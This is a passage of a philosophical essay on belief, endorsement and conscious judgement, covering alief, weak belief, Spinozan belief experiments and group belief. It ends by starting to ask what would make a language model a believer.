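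### Trembling on the glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) asks what is going on in the minds of visitors who walk out onto it but are frightened. She thinks they surely believe that the walkway will hold. They say it is safe, would bet that it is, draw conclusions from its being safe, and mostly act accordingly.

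Gendler considers several other explanations and rejects them. The visitor isn't trying to fool anybody. She isn't deceiving herself either, since she readily says that the glass is safe. Nor is she taking a risk and hoping for the best, as she would be if she had doubts. Forgetting can't explain her fear, because someone who had forgotten the glass beneath her would do something more dramatic than hesitate. In an example from her own life, Gendler borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While explaining this to him, and thinking about the missing wallet, she reached into her bag for it to put the cash in.

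Gendler calls the state behind such reactions "alief". An alief is a cluster of associations triggered by something in a person's mind or surroundings. It normally includes a representation, a feeling and a readiness to behave in a certain way. On the Skywalk, the alief includes the appearance of a cliff, fear and the beginnings of a retreat. Aliefs lead to behaviour directly, without having to combine with desires as beliefs do.

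She also argues that an alief doesn't require a person to regard anything as true, even in the broad sense that covers supposing and imagining. She cites two studies by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In the first, participants watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide, although they had chosen which bottle got that label. One could say that they imagined it held poison. In the follow-up, the second label read "*not* sodium cyanide, *not* poison", and people still tended to avoid that bottle. They had no reason to regard it as true, even in imagination, that this bottle held poison, so the word "cyanide" seems to have been enough to put them off.

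If Gendler is right, the visitor on the Skywalk neither believes nor endorses the claim that the walkway is dangerous, and her fear comes from something else. She would then not be an example of belief without endorsement.

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses the Skywalk to criticise the view that people's beliefs are what they say and consciously judge, and recommends an account based on action. But such an account doesn't clearly imply that a trembling visitor believes the glass is unsafe. The trembling may be evidence of that belief, but walking out over the canyon is also an action, and a much riskier one for someone who holds it. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real category but gives it a smaller role in explaining behaviour than Gendler does. She treats the Skywalk visitor and a professed anti-racist who shows racist tendencies in everyday life as two of many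 cases where people affirm one thing and partly behave as if they thought another.

The two cases needn't be treated alike. The visitor's fear disappears when she steps back onto rock, and it doesn't affect what she advises her friends to do. A manager might sincerely say that the races are equal, but expect less of her black employees when she assigns work, writes references and plans promotions. That expectation guides what she does in many situations, so calling it an alief would understate it. It might be a belief that conflicts with what she says, or she might be in between believing and not believing, as Schwitzgebel says of such people.

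### Beliefs kept against one's better judgement

A husband has convinced himself that his wife is having an affair. A counsellor takes him through the evidence, and he sincerely agrees that it doesn't show she is. That night he checks her phone anyway. She comes home late, as he expected, and he plans his week around catching her out. He tells the counsellor that he knows he is wrong but can't stop thinking it.

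Huddleston (2012), in *Naughty beliefs*, argues that someone can consciously believe p while also consciously believing that this very belief is false, which most philosophers would deny. He thinks this can happen when a person takes the world to be a certain way, admits that he does, and on reflection disavows that view of the world. Huddleston argues that the disavowed state still deserves the name "belief", and he calls it naughty by comparison with a toddler who won't obey.

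The husband's disapproval of his belief may seem to show that he doesn't endorse it, but Overgaard and Salice reply that holding a proposition true need not involve approving of it on reflection, or concluding that it is true after weighing everything. On their view, the husband holds it true both that his wife is having an affair and that she isn't. Holding both true may be irrational, but it isn't obviously impossible.

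This reply saves the equivalence, but perhaps too easily. Overgaard and Salice say that nobody can believe p without "in any way" holding p true. They need evidence that the husband holds the proposition true other than the fact that he believes it, because otherwise no case could count against their claim.

The wider functional role from the account of holding true can supply a test. The husband's suspicion affects what he looks for, what surprises him, what he infers from a late train and what he plans for the following week, even though he has no further belief that makes it useful to act as if his wife were unfaithful. So he holds it true that she is unfaithful, whatever he thinks of himself for suspecting her. By the same test, the visitor on the Skywalk doesn't hold it true that the glass will break. Overgaard and Salice are less sure about her and suggest that perhaps she takes the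 situation to be unsafe, which may be true of some visitors. A woman who refuses to let her children onto the glass, but can't say why, has more than a momentary reaction, and we have more reason to say both that she believes it is dangerous and that she holds this true.

The husband's case also shows that people can break the rule against endorsing contradictory contents. He knows that he is thinking of the same woman each time. Pierre didn't break the rule, because he didn't know that his two thoughts were about one city.

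### Believing what one would not assert

A canvasser in a mayoral election thinks that Ortiz has a 40 per cent chance of winning, Bell 35 per cent and Chandra 25 per cent. When a colleague asks who is going to win, she answers, "I think Ortiz will." This sounds natural, but she wouldn't say flatly, "Ortiz will win", and she thinks Ortiz is more likely to lose than to win.

Examples like this suggest that believing takes very little. *Belief is weak* (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre 2016) argues that thinking a proposition likely can be enough for believing it, but that properly asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Many epistemologists assume instead that believing something and asserting it require the same evidence. *Strong Belief is Ordinary* (Clarke 2022) summarises the weak attitude as thinking a proposition likelier than the alternatives that matter in the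 conversation. That fits the canvasser, who would count as believing that Ortiz will win while thinking it 40 per cent likely.

If this is what belief is, then people believe many things without holding them true in the way the engineer holds it true that the bridge will bear the lorry. The canvasser, for example, has picked a favourite among the possible answers but hasn't settled which one is true.

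Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre support their view with evidence from how people talk. "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, but "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. Many people will also say they believe their lottery ticket will lose, but would hesitate to assert that it will. Their most technical argument concerns negation. When someone says "I don't think she's coming", listeners take the speaker to mean "I think she isn't coming". Linguists call this neg-raising. The verbs "want", "like" and "recommend" behave in the same way, but "need", "love", "demand" and "is certain" don't. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre claim that only weak verbs for states of mind allow neg-raising, and conclude that "believe" and "think" are weak too.

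Clarke replies that phrases such as "I believe" often serve as hedges, which soften a claim about the weather instead of describing the speaker's mind. He compares this use to a remark attributed to the American congressman Thaddeus Stevens. When Abraham Lincoln asked whether a certain politician would steal, Stevens replied that the man wouldn't steal a red-hot stove. The remark would have made its point even if it were literally false because the man would have found a way to take the stove. Similarly, "I believe it's raining" could be acceptable because it conveys a cautious opinion about the rain, even if the speaker doesn't literally believe that it's raining. Clarke suggests that the lottery case puzzles people because they feel pulled both ways about believing, as well as about asserting, that a ticket will lose.

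But hedging doesn't explain why "Joan thinks it's raining, but she isn't sure" sounds just as good, since the speaker is describing Joan rather than softening their own claim. So some ordinary reports do seem to ascribe a weak state.

Clarke's main argument is compatible with this. He points out that even if the verbs "believe" and "think" are weak, English has other expressions for ascribing belief that fail the tests for weakness. "Is convinced that" is one example. "Joan isn't convinced that it's raining" doesn't mean that she is convinced it isn't, and "Joan is convinced that it's raining, but she isn't sure" sounds odd. The ordinary idea of belief may therefore include a strong attitude as well as a weak one.

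Chalmers's distinction between belief reports and the states behind them makes this easier to accept. His formula says that Joan stands in the reported relation to p if she endorses something coordinate with p. For weak reports, one could replace this with the condition that

there is some q such that Joan is confident enough of q for the context, and q is coordinate with p

The report would then be weak, since "The canvasser thinks Ortiz will win" would be true even though she doesn't endorse the proposition that Ortiz will win. But this option requires giving up the simple definition of belief as endorsement for ordinary uses of "believes" and limiting it to a stronger attitude.

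One could avoid that by saying, as Overgaard and Salice do, that endorsement comes in degrees. Someone might be certain that Paris is the largest city in France and less confident that Marseille is the second largest, and the difference might show in how she bets. A weak belief would then be a weak endorsement. This works well for Marseille but badly for the canvasser, because someone who gives a proposition a 40 per cent chance gives its negation 60 per cent. If degrees of endorsement are just degrees of confidence, she endorses the claim that Ortiz will lose more strongly than the claim that Ortiz will win. Yet she would never describe herself as thinking both that Ortiz will win and that Ortiz will lose.

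Degrees of confidence also don't capture whether a person has settled a question. A man with one of a million lottery tickets may be more confident that it will lose than that his brother's flight lands at six. He will set off for the airport without reconsidering the time, but he keeps the ticket and checks the numbers. Similarly, the woman in Shah and Velleman's example who has added up a column of figures may be almost certain of her total and still treat it as a hypothesis until she has checked it. So endorsement seems to be partial in two ways. A person can be more or less confident of a proposition, and she can rely on it in more or less of what she does without reconsidering whether it is true. Greater confidence usually comes with more of this reliance, but the lottery example shows that it doesn't have to.

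### Does understanding already involve believing?

All these cases depend on the assumption that people can understand a proposition before they take a position on it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert denied that they can in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), which defends the Spinozan theory of belief against the Cartesian one.

Gilbert explained the difference with two libraries. In one, the staff put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every work of non-fiction. In the other, they tag only the novels, so readers take an untagged book to be non-fiction. Readers can tell the books apart equally well in both libraries unless something interrupts the tagging. A new novel without a tag is unclassified in the first library, but in the second a reader will take it for non-fiction. Gilbert thought that minds work like the second library, in that people represent every claim they understand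 as true and have to do extra work to mark one as false.

Mandelbaum defends a strong version of the view in *Thinking is Believing* (2014). He thinks that if a speaker announces that all the sentences he is about to read aloud are false, the audience will still believe each one as they hear it.

Gilbert's theory would not separate belief from endorsement. If he is right, the student who reads in a textbook exercise that the bridge will hold both believes it and holds it true for a moment. The theory would instead count against accounts such as Kriegel's, on which judging is entertaining a proposition plus affirming it. If accepting a proposition comes with understanding it, then rejecting it is the step that needs an explanation.

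Gilbert's comparison with libraries can be tested. If people accept claims automatically but need effort to reject them, then interrupting them should affect how they judge false claims but not how they judge true ones.

### The experiments

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) carried out this test in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. They told students they would be learning Hopi words. A sentence such as "A monishna is a star" appeared on a screen, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone then interrupted the student, who had to press a button. Afterwards the students saw the sentences again and had to say which were true. Without an interruption, they correctly identified 55 per cent of the true sentences and the same percentage of the false ones. With an interruption, they correctly identified 58 per cent of the true sentences but only 35 per cent of the false ones.

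Gilbert's theory predicts this result, but the experiment tested students' memory for labels, and they had no opinion about monishnas beyond what the screen told them. Guessing could produce the same pattern. If interruptions make people forget both kinds of label, and they answer "true" whenever they have forgotten, they will get the true sentences right as often as before and the false ones wrong more often, without having believed any of the sentences when they read them.

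A second experiment came closer to measuring belief. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, had students read reports of two crimes as the text moved across a screen. They told the students that black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Some students also had to watch for a particular digit while they read. At the end, the students recommended prison sentences of up to 20 years.

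Students who could read undisturbed recommended an average prison term of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Among students who were also watching for digits, the averages were 11.15 and 5.83 years. So the distracted students based their decisions partly on statements they had been warned were false. This is better evidence of belief than an answer in a vocabulary test, but it doesn't show when the students came to believe the statements. They might have understood a red statement without believing it, failed to store its colour because they were busy with the digits, and taken it for fact later, when they were deciding on a prison term. Both studies used fairly small samples of American students.

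Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) used similar crime reports in *The Power of the Truth Bias* and found that false statements influenced people's judgements and memories even without a distracting task. This supports the claim that people give too much weight to information they know to be false. It fits less well with Gilbert's explanation, which implies that readers with enough time and attention should be able to reject such information.

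Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out in *Believe It or Not* that some sentences tell us little if they are false. If it is false that a man walks barefoot to work, we learn almost nothing about him, but if it is false that he owns a television, we learn that he has none. In their experiments, interrupting people impaired memory for falsity only with sentences of the first kind. This was again a test of memory, but the result matters because Gilbert's theory predicts that an interruption should interfere with rejecting *any* false sentence. The Hopi sentences were all uninformative when false, since knowing that a monishna isn't a star leaves open what it is.

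In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used claims that people could check against their own knowledge. They found that people with relevant knowledge rejected false claims efficiently, even while a second task took up their attention. Because participants judged the claims using their own beliefs, this study is more relevant to everyday reading than studies that use invented vocabulary.

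Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) tested Gilbert's idea of tagging more directly in *Spinoza's Error*. Their participants studied trivia statements from three sources. One gave only true statements, one gave only false ones, and one gave half of each. Some participants learned in advance how reliable each source was. If people tag only false statements, this information should mainly help them remember which statements came from the source that gave only false ones. It improved memory for the sources of true and false statements alike, but not for statements from the source that was right half the time. Participants who had the information remembered truth and falsity equally well after 20 minutes and, in a second experiment, after a week. Nadarevic and Erdfelder conclude that people tag both kinds of statement, as in the first library. Because they measured memory for sources, their results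 bear on how people store truth and falsity, and only indirectly on what participants believed while reading.

Street and Richardson (2015) argued in *Descartes Versus Spinoza* that earlier studies made people appear to believe what they heard by forcing them to choose between "true" and "false". When participants could also say they were unsure, the bias towards "true" went away. This suggests that at least some of the earlier "true" answers were guesses by people who had no view.

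Vorms and colleagues (2022) then repeated the Hopi experiment in a preregistered study, *Plausibility Matters*, adding sentences that varied in plausibility. Interruption biased people towards calling plausible sentences true, as Gilbert's theory implies, but towards calling implausible sentences false. If understanding a sentence always began with accepting it, plausibility shouldn't make a difference so early. The study used the same kind of memory test as the original, so a sceptic can still say that people were guessing, this time based on what sounded likely. But that explanation doesn't help Gilbert, because it applies at least as well to his own results.

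Taken together, the later studies count against the claim that understanding *always* brings belief with it. They are consistent with the weaker claim that people often assume that what they read is true and need attention to keep track of the exceptions. This habit is sensible because speakers mostly tell the truth, and it doesn't require any special connection between understanding and believing. Overgaard and Salice add the example of journal referees, who easily understand sentences without believing them.

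Mandelbaum could reply that the referees do believe each sentence, but too briefly for them or an experimenter to notice. No result described here rules that out. But such a belief would end before it could affect what a referee infers, expects or does, so it is hard to see why it would count as a belief rather than just an understanding of the sentence.

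## Whether endorsement requires conscious judgement

Three directors of a bridge-building firm must decide whether to bid for a contract. They agree that the job will make money if steel stays cheap, the welders are free and the permit arrives by spring, and will otherwise lose money. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three privately expect a loss. But the firm's rules require a separate vote on each condition. Each passes two to one, and the minutes record that the job will make money. The firm then bids, orders steel and sends its bank a confident forecast.

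None of the directors believes that the job will make money, but perhaps the firm does. On the functional account of endorsement, whether it does depends on the role the recorded view then plays in the firm, and the firm doesn't have to be conscious. Overgaard and Salice argue instead that endorsing a proposition involves being disposed to judge consciously that it is true, so anything that can't judge consciously has no beliefs. They aimed this argument at companies and other groups, but it would apply equally to a machine.

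### Can a group believe something?

Overgaard (2019), in *Can groups believe that p?*, asks whether teams and corporations have beliefs over and above those of their members. Several philosophers say that they literally do. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can believe something even though every member personally believes the opposite. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can combine its members' attitudes into a single system of its own, which may differ from what the members think on some propositions.

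Most of these philosophers don't claim that groups have experiences. Deborah Tollefsen, for instance, says that a group experiences nothing except through its members, but she still regards some groups as agents with beliefs. Overgaard and Salice ask whether these two views are consistent. They focus on belief because it seems to be the mental state that needs consciousness least. Pains are conscious episodes, but a person can go on believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus while asleep. Tim Crane even holds that there is nothing it is like to believe something, because beliefs are standing states and only passing thoughts are conscious.

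A more familiar objection is that groups accept things without believing them. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, imagines ten friends who settle on Banff for a camping trip. On Margaret Gilbert's account, they believe as a group that Banff is the best place if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body", even if each privately prefers somewhere else. Shokri compares this to two chess players who need a second white queen and agree to use a captured black one. They are committed to treating it as white for the rest of the game, but neither believes it is white.

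Shokri therefore requires that most members of a group believe the proposition, given the group's own considerations, and believe that most of the others do too. The bridge firm passes this test only if a director who expects a loss can still believe that, going by the firm's own votes, the job will make money.

Other philosophers object that any mind requires consciousness. John Searle argued that we always think of an object under some aspect, as when Lois thinks of a man as Superman and not as Clark Kent, and that only consciousness can explain this. (Chalmers explains the same feature of Lois's thoughts with primary intensions, which he defines without mentioning consciousness.) Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that anything with a mind must have experiences, and that groups, which have none, can't be accountable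 for what they do. Overgaard and Salice don't need a claim this strong. They can accept that the firm's minutes represent the job as profitable and ask only what would make this the firm's belief.

### The Argument from Endorsement

Their argument, which they call the Argument from Endorsement, runs as follows:

1. A subject that believes p endorses p.
2. A subject that endorses p is disposed, in the right circumstances, to judge consciously that p.
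3. So a subject that can't judge anything consciously has no beliefs.

If groups have no consciousness of their own, it follows that they have no beliefs.

The first premise needs little defence, since endorsing p here means holding it true. The argument therefore depends on the claim about conscious judgement.

Overgaard and Salice use "judging that p" to mean consciously thinking that p and consciously assenting to it. They describe assenting as having it seem to you that p. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" could run through someone's head like a line from a song, without her assenting to it. She could also judge that Paris is the capital by thinking only "Paris!" They find it very plausible that animals and infants think without words, so they aren't restricting belief to creatures that can talk. By "seeming" they mean how things seem to someone when she considers the question,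 not how they look to her, since the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

People can judge what they don't believe. In one of Overgaard and Salice's examples, a traveller judges that her flight leaves at noon, and later realises that she knew all along that it leaves at 12.45. People also have countless beliefs that they rarely or never bring to mind, so the premise requires only a disposition to judge. Overgaard and Salice don't list all the circumstances in which this disposition should show itself, but those they mention include being awake, considering whether p, and being free from confusion and self-deception. Willingness to speak isn't among them. A completely paralysed patient may have beliefs that he can't report, and a bigot may have beliefs that he would be ashamed to report.

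### Two reasons for the premise

Overgaard and Salice explain endorsement as a disposition to judge consciously, partly because nothing else seems to explain it. They reject explanations based on direction of fit, inference and behaviour, and they are unwilling to call endorsement indefinable.

This reasoning works only if Overgaard and Salice have considered every serious rival. A functionalist would appeal to the wider functional role, in which a state guides both inference and action whatever the person's goals are. This combination separates Alston's commander from a believer without any appeal to experience, but they don't discuss anything like it.

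They could point out that the wider role includes surprise, which people feel. The functionalist would then have to describe surprise by its effects, such as stopping, checking again and changing plans. The bridge firm could do all of this if the price of steel doubled.

Their own explanation is also incomplete. Conscious assent is supposed to be more than having a thought in mind, but they describe the extra part only by saying that the thought seems true. We can recognise this from our own case, and that may be enough. But assent is still no less basic than the indefinable attitude they wanted to avoid.

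Their other reason is that denying the premise seems incoherent. Suppose someone is awake and alert, her memory is working well, and she is considering whether p. If p wouldn't seem true to her in any circumstances, however carefully she thought about it, then surely she doesn't take it to be true. They compare her to a person who isn't disposed to find the taste of chili pleasant. That person doesn't like the taste, even if it activates a pleasure centre in her brain.

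This is convincing about people. If Joan considered carefully whether Hesperus is Phosphorus, and the claim didn't strike her as true at all, we wouldn't say that she believed it. But a functionalist can explain why without mentioning consciousness. All the example requires is a principle like this:

A subject endorses p only if, when the question of whether p is true comes up and the subject is working properly, it settles on p and relies on that answer.

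Joan fails this test in the imagined case, but the bridge firm may pass it. If the bank asks whether the job will make money, the finance officer looks up the minutes, the firm answers yes, and its later decisions depend on that answer. So a functionalist can accept the intuition about Joan and still reject the premise.

The comparison with chili doesn't settle whether endorsement requires conscious judgement. Pleasure is a feeling, so we would expect liking a taste to involve being disposed to feel it, but holding something true may not be like this.

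Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, gives another reason to connect belief with consciousness. He imagines Karl, an early human without language, who is starving and eats vanilla ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, something scrambles the symbols in Karl's brain, so that his store of beliefs contains the sentence "this tastes horribly bitter and disgusting". His experiences don't change, and he keeps eating just as eagerly. Pautz thinks Karl obviously still believes that it tastes good. He concludes that a conscious being's beliefs can't change radically unless its experiences, or its dispositions to act consciously, change too.

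Pautz seems right about Karl, but a functionalist could agree. Karl's dispositions stay the same throughout, so the case is mainly a problem for theories that identify beliefs with stored sentences. Pautz also limits his principle to individuals who have experiences, so it doesn't rule out that something without experiences could have beliefs.

### The rule that a speaker can't state

The best test of the premise would be a state that works like a belief even though its owner isn't disposed to judge its content true. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich described some states that come close, which he called "subdoxastic" (below the level of belief) because they help cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves.

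Overgaard and Salice use one of Stich's examples, a native English speaker's information about grammar. She can hear at once that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not. Both sentences put the verb before its subject, which English allows only in certain constructions. Perhaps some state in her represents this rule. (Stich doubted that speakers have a state with exactly this content, but he accepted that one could exist.) A grammarian can state the rule, but if we ask the ordinary speaker whether she believes it, she will not know what to say.

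She might be able to work out the rule by collecting examples and looking for a pattern. But then, Overgaard and Salice say, she would be forming a belief, not discovering one she already had. Until then, the rule won't seem true to her. They conclude that she doesn't endorse it, whereas the grammarian does.

That conclusion seems right, although tacit beliefs are a problem for their explanation. People who have never considered whether kangaroos can fly may answer by quickly inferring it from what they know about kangaroos. If using inference shows that a person is forming a new belief, they didn't already believe that kangaroos can't fly. If a little inference doesn't matter, Overgaard and Salice need to explain why the speaker's longer inference does.

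Stich gave another explanation, that beliefs are inferentially integrated, meaning they can combine with a person's other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a friend tells the speaker, "If English allows this order only in those constructions, then I owe you ten pounds." If she believed the rule, she could conclude that he owes her money. But the state in her head can't take part in that inference, and it affects very little besides which sentences sound right to her.

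Overgaard and Salice doubt that having few inferential connections is a separate reason why subdoxastic states aren't beliefs. Most cognitive scientists accept that some inference is unconscious, so a subdoxastic state could in principle have a large network of inferential connections. It would lack only conscious ones, and they take that lack to be the real reason it isn't a belief.

But we can't choose between these explanations by looking at the actual speaker, because her state lacks both conscious access and wide connections. To separate them, we would have to imagine that the rule never seemed true to her but still affected which bets she took, what she taught her children and how she answered her friend. It would then be much less obvious that she didn't believe it.

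Pautz's other example about Karl has the same limitation. A detector in Karl's brain produces the symbol "167 things are behind me" whenever there are exactly 167 things behind his head, and the symbol makes him walk forward. Karl clearly doesn't believe that there are 167 things behind him. As Pautz says, he has no idea what is there and no way of thinking about large exact numbers. But the symbol also has hardly any effects, so the functional account also implies that Karl lacks the belief.

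### Repressed beliefs

A man has resented his father for years. He avoids his father's letters, expects contempt from every employer and changes the subject when anyone mentions his childhood. A psychoanalyst says that the man believes his father despised him but has repressed the belief. However long the man thinks about it, it will never seem to him that his father despised him. If the psychoanalyst is right, people can have beliefs that they aren't disposed to judge true.

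Overgaard and Salice give two possible replies, which they take from the philosophy of dispositions. A fragile glass wrapped in packing won't break if someone hits it, but it is still fragile. The packing "masks" its disposition to break. Similarly, the man might still be disposed to judge that his father despised him, even though repression stops him from making that judgement.

Alternatively, repression might be a "fink", something that removes a disposition just as a test of it begins, as if a sorcerer made the glass tough just before the hammer landed. The man would then lose his disposition whenever he started to think about his father. Overgaard and Salice say that he would also lose the belief while the disposition is gone.

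If the fink reply is right, the man stops believing this about his father when he begins to think about him. That is odd, because he may then grow tense and change the subject, and the belief was supposed to explain why. A defender of this reply could say that a representation remains and causes the tension without being a belief. But then the representation explains what he does whether or not it counts as a belief, so the label adds little.

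Masking is the better reply, but it makes the premise harder to test, because we need some way to tell a masked disposition from one that doesn't exist. Suppose that after a year of therapy the man says, "I knew all along that he despised me." The therapist may have uncovered his belief, or she may have given him a new one. The best evidence that she uncovered it is how he behaved before therapy, including the letters and the employers. Someone who uses that evidence is deciding what he believed by the functional role of his state, as the functionalist recommends.

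Of course, psychoanalysts may be wrong that people repress beliefs. The case shows only that they can describe such a belief without obvious incoherence.

### The dilemma about lower standards

Defenders of group belief can also say that even if a person's beliefs require conscious judgement, a company's may not. Georg Theiner has called it "suspiciously anthropocentric" to insist that they must. Margaret Gilbert and Daniel Pilchman distinguish individual belief from group belief, and claim only that groups have the second kind.

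Overgaard and Salice reply with a dilemma that starts from a principle defenders of group minds often use themselves. If meeting certain conditions is enough for a mental state in one system, it should be enough in another, unless the systems differ in a way that matters to that state. For example, defenders argue that some companies meet the conditions for being an agent, and that it would be prejudice to refuse to call them agents merely because they aren't human.

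Suppose a state of a company counts as a belief because it represents something, influences what the company does and has some connections with other such states. The speaker's grammatical information may meet these conditions too. If the defender says that this information is a belief, she contradicts the conclusion that subdoxastic states aren't beliefs. If she says that it isn't, she holds people to a stricter standard than companies. She can't justify the difference by pointing out that people are conscious, because she has already said that consciousness doesn't matter.

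Margaret Gilbert has answered objections of this general sort by saying that if group beliefs lack some feature that philosophers call essential to belief, perhaps it isn't essential. Overgaard and Salice respond that she would then have to change what she says about human beings as well.

The objection is right that we shouldn't use a lower standard of belief for companies than for people. But a defender can answer it by applying the same high standard to both, namely whether a state fills the wider functional role of belief. The speaker's grammatical information doesn't fill that role, so it isn't a belief. A company's view might fill it, and would then be a belief. If a hidden state in a person also filled it, we would have good reason to call that a belief too.

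Margaret Gilbert can avoid this problem in a different way, because she considers a joint commitment among the members sufficient for group belief. The speaker's grammatical information can't meet that condition because it involves no members, so the principle of equal treatment doesn't turn it into a belief. But her condition faces Shokri's objection that people can also be jointly committed to a pretence.

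The high standard may leave few groups with beliefs. A company can announce that its product is safe while its engineers write warnings and its lawyers set money aside for claims. The announcement guides only the press office, so it is more like a press officer's statement than a belief. The bridge firm comes closer to meeting the standard, because its view that the job will make money affects purchasing, borrowing and planning. But the more cash the directors quietly keep in reserve because they each expect a loss, the less the recorded view guides the firm. Bryce Huebner also expects groups with beliefs in the full sense to be extremely rare, though he thinks a highly integrated research organisation such as CERN might be one.

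No director of the bridge firm judges that the job will make money, so the firm can't get that conscious judgement from its members. Overgaard and Salice also think that a group doesn't consciously judge something just because its members do. They imagine that Jack's body contains tiny people, some of whom consciously judge what one of Jack's subdoxastic states represents. Jack himself still isn't disposed to judge it, so the state isn't *his* belief. If this is right, even a judgement that every director shared wouldn't thereby be the firm's.

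### Access without experience

So far, "conscious" has had only one meaning here, but philosophers often distinguish two. A state is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes chili. A state is *access* conscious if its content is available throughout a system for free use in reasoning and controlling action. Ned Block introduced these terms, and Chalmers draws a similar distinction.

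The distinction gives defenders of group belief another reply. If the Argument from Endorsement shows only that believers need access consciousness, it doesn't count against group belief, because its defenders never denied that groups have access consciousness. List says that group agents certainly have it. *What it might be like to be a group agent* makes a similar contrast, noting that people often describe corporations as aware of economic conditions when they make decisions, but find it much harder to conceive of a corporation having experiences. A corporate agent would then resemble what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves intelligently but feels nothing.

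This reply works only if the argument concerns access consciousness alone and something without any experiences can have it. Overgaard and Salice dispute both points.

Access consciousness might not be possible without phenomenal consciousness, or experience. The two might be the same thing, as water and H2O are, or access might depend on experience, as the fragility of a glass depends on its structure. Block thinks a single state can have access without experience. He describes a patient who regards himself as blind but can read words in a small part of his visual field, and who apparently just knows which word is there. But that patient has many other experiences, and Block denies that a creature with none could have access consciousness. He compares access consciousness to a parquet floor, which needs another floor beneath it.

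None of this gives a functionalist much reason to worry. If the two kinds of consciousness are identical, a company with access consciousness also has experiences, so the Argument from Endorsement doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. If access needs an underlying basis, the way the company is organised might be that basis. Block's claim is partly about what we would be willing to call "consciousness", so a functionalist can drop that word and say only that the information is available to the whole company.

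Overgaard and Salice put more weight on the claim that access can't explain conscious judgement. They return to Jack, who believes that penguins live at the South Pole. When he is looking for beer in the fridge, the information about penguins may be ready for use without his thinking about penguins. Adding another state with the same content, also ready for use, doesn't explain how he comes to think about them, because he would then have two such states and still no thought about penguins. Adding a state that represents his belief, instead of repeating its content, doesn't help either, because it too is only ready for use.

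They conclude that what is missing is experience. Jack brings his belief to mind when he makes a judgement that is both available for use and phenomenally conscious. They admit they haven't ruled out every other explanation, but think it is up to their opponents to provide one.

Their opponents can do so by distinguishing being ready for use from being used. Money in a wallet is ready to spend. Putting more money in a second wallet doesn't spend any, but it doesn't follow that spending is a kind of feeling, since spending money is just handing it over. Similarly, Jack uses his information about penguins when a quiz question makes him retrieve it, settle on an answer and write it down. Unlike mere availability, this is an event, and we can describe it without saying what it is like for Jack.

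Overgaard and Salice could reply that unconscious processes, such as the speaker's grammatical system, use information too. They would be right, so the functionalist has to require that the whole subject uses the information to settle the question, and that the answer then guides whatever else the subject does. This may still not amount to *conscious* judgement, but the functionalist was only trying to explain endorsement.

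Block's imaginary "super-blindsighter" shows where the two sides disagree. She has no visual experience in part of her visual field, but when an X appears there, she just knows it. Unlike CLT, the stroke patient who had to be made to guess, she relies on this information freely in reasoning and action. She certainly seems to believe that there is an X. Overgaard and Salice would say this is because she can think about the X consciously, with an experience of thinking.

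Suppose she loses that experience too, but still walks round the X, warns other people about it, draws conclusions from its being there and looks again if her hand meets empty air. Overgaard and Salice say that she no longer has conscious access to the information, and they may well be right. But it doesn't follow that she no longer believes there is an X. For that, they need the premise that endorsement requires conscious judgement, and their reasons for it were the incomplete survey of rivals and the intuition that a functionalist can explain in another way.

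Even if the whole argument succeeds, it leaves several positions open. Someone could say that groups have desires and intentions but no beliefs, though this is awkward for philosophers who think that desiring something depends on believing it to be good. Groups might instead have simpler representations, comparable to the speaker's grammatical information. Or groups might be conscious. Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, and Overgaard and Salice say that nothing in their paper counts against this. They suggest that supporters of group minds might do better to defend group consciousness than group belief without it.

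If no group is conscious and the argument is sound, the bridge firm endorses nothing. By Chalmers's formula, the report "The firm believes that the job will make money" is then false, because the firm endorses no content that could match the report's. A banker who makes the report may still be right to predict that the firm will order steel. Overgaard and Salice accept that people who mainly want to explain and predict what groups do may not need to care whether groups literally have beliefs.

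## What it would take for a language model to hold a belief

Anna is staying in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres. She asks the AI assistant on her phone what temperature water boils at. It answers that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level but at about 90 where she is. At dinner she tells a friend, "The model believes that water boils at 100 degrees." Anna can predict a good deal by talking this way, like the banker who expects the bridge firm to order steel. But is what she says true?

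On Chalmers's account of belief reports, it is true if the model endorses some content that is coordinate with the one her that-clause expresses. So there are three things to ask:

1. What does "the model" refer to?
2. Does that thing endorse anything, or does it only represent things?
3. Does anything it endorses match "water boils at 100 degrees", as Anna uses those words?

This division applies Chalmers's account of reports about people to language models, though he doesn't propose it himself. It is useful because Anna's report could fail at any of these points, and because philosophers who disagree about belief in language models are often answering different questions.

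### What Anna is talking to

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews philosophers' views on which entity, if any, has the mental states people ascribe to language models. Chalmers denies that it is the model. Strictly speaking, a model is an abstract function defined by a network's design and trained weights. It needn't be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs seems to fit it.

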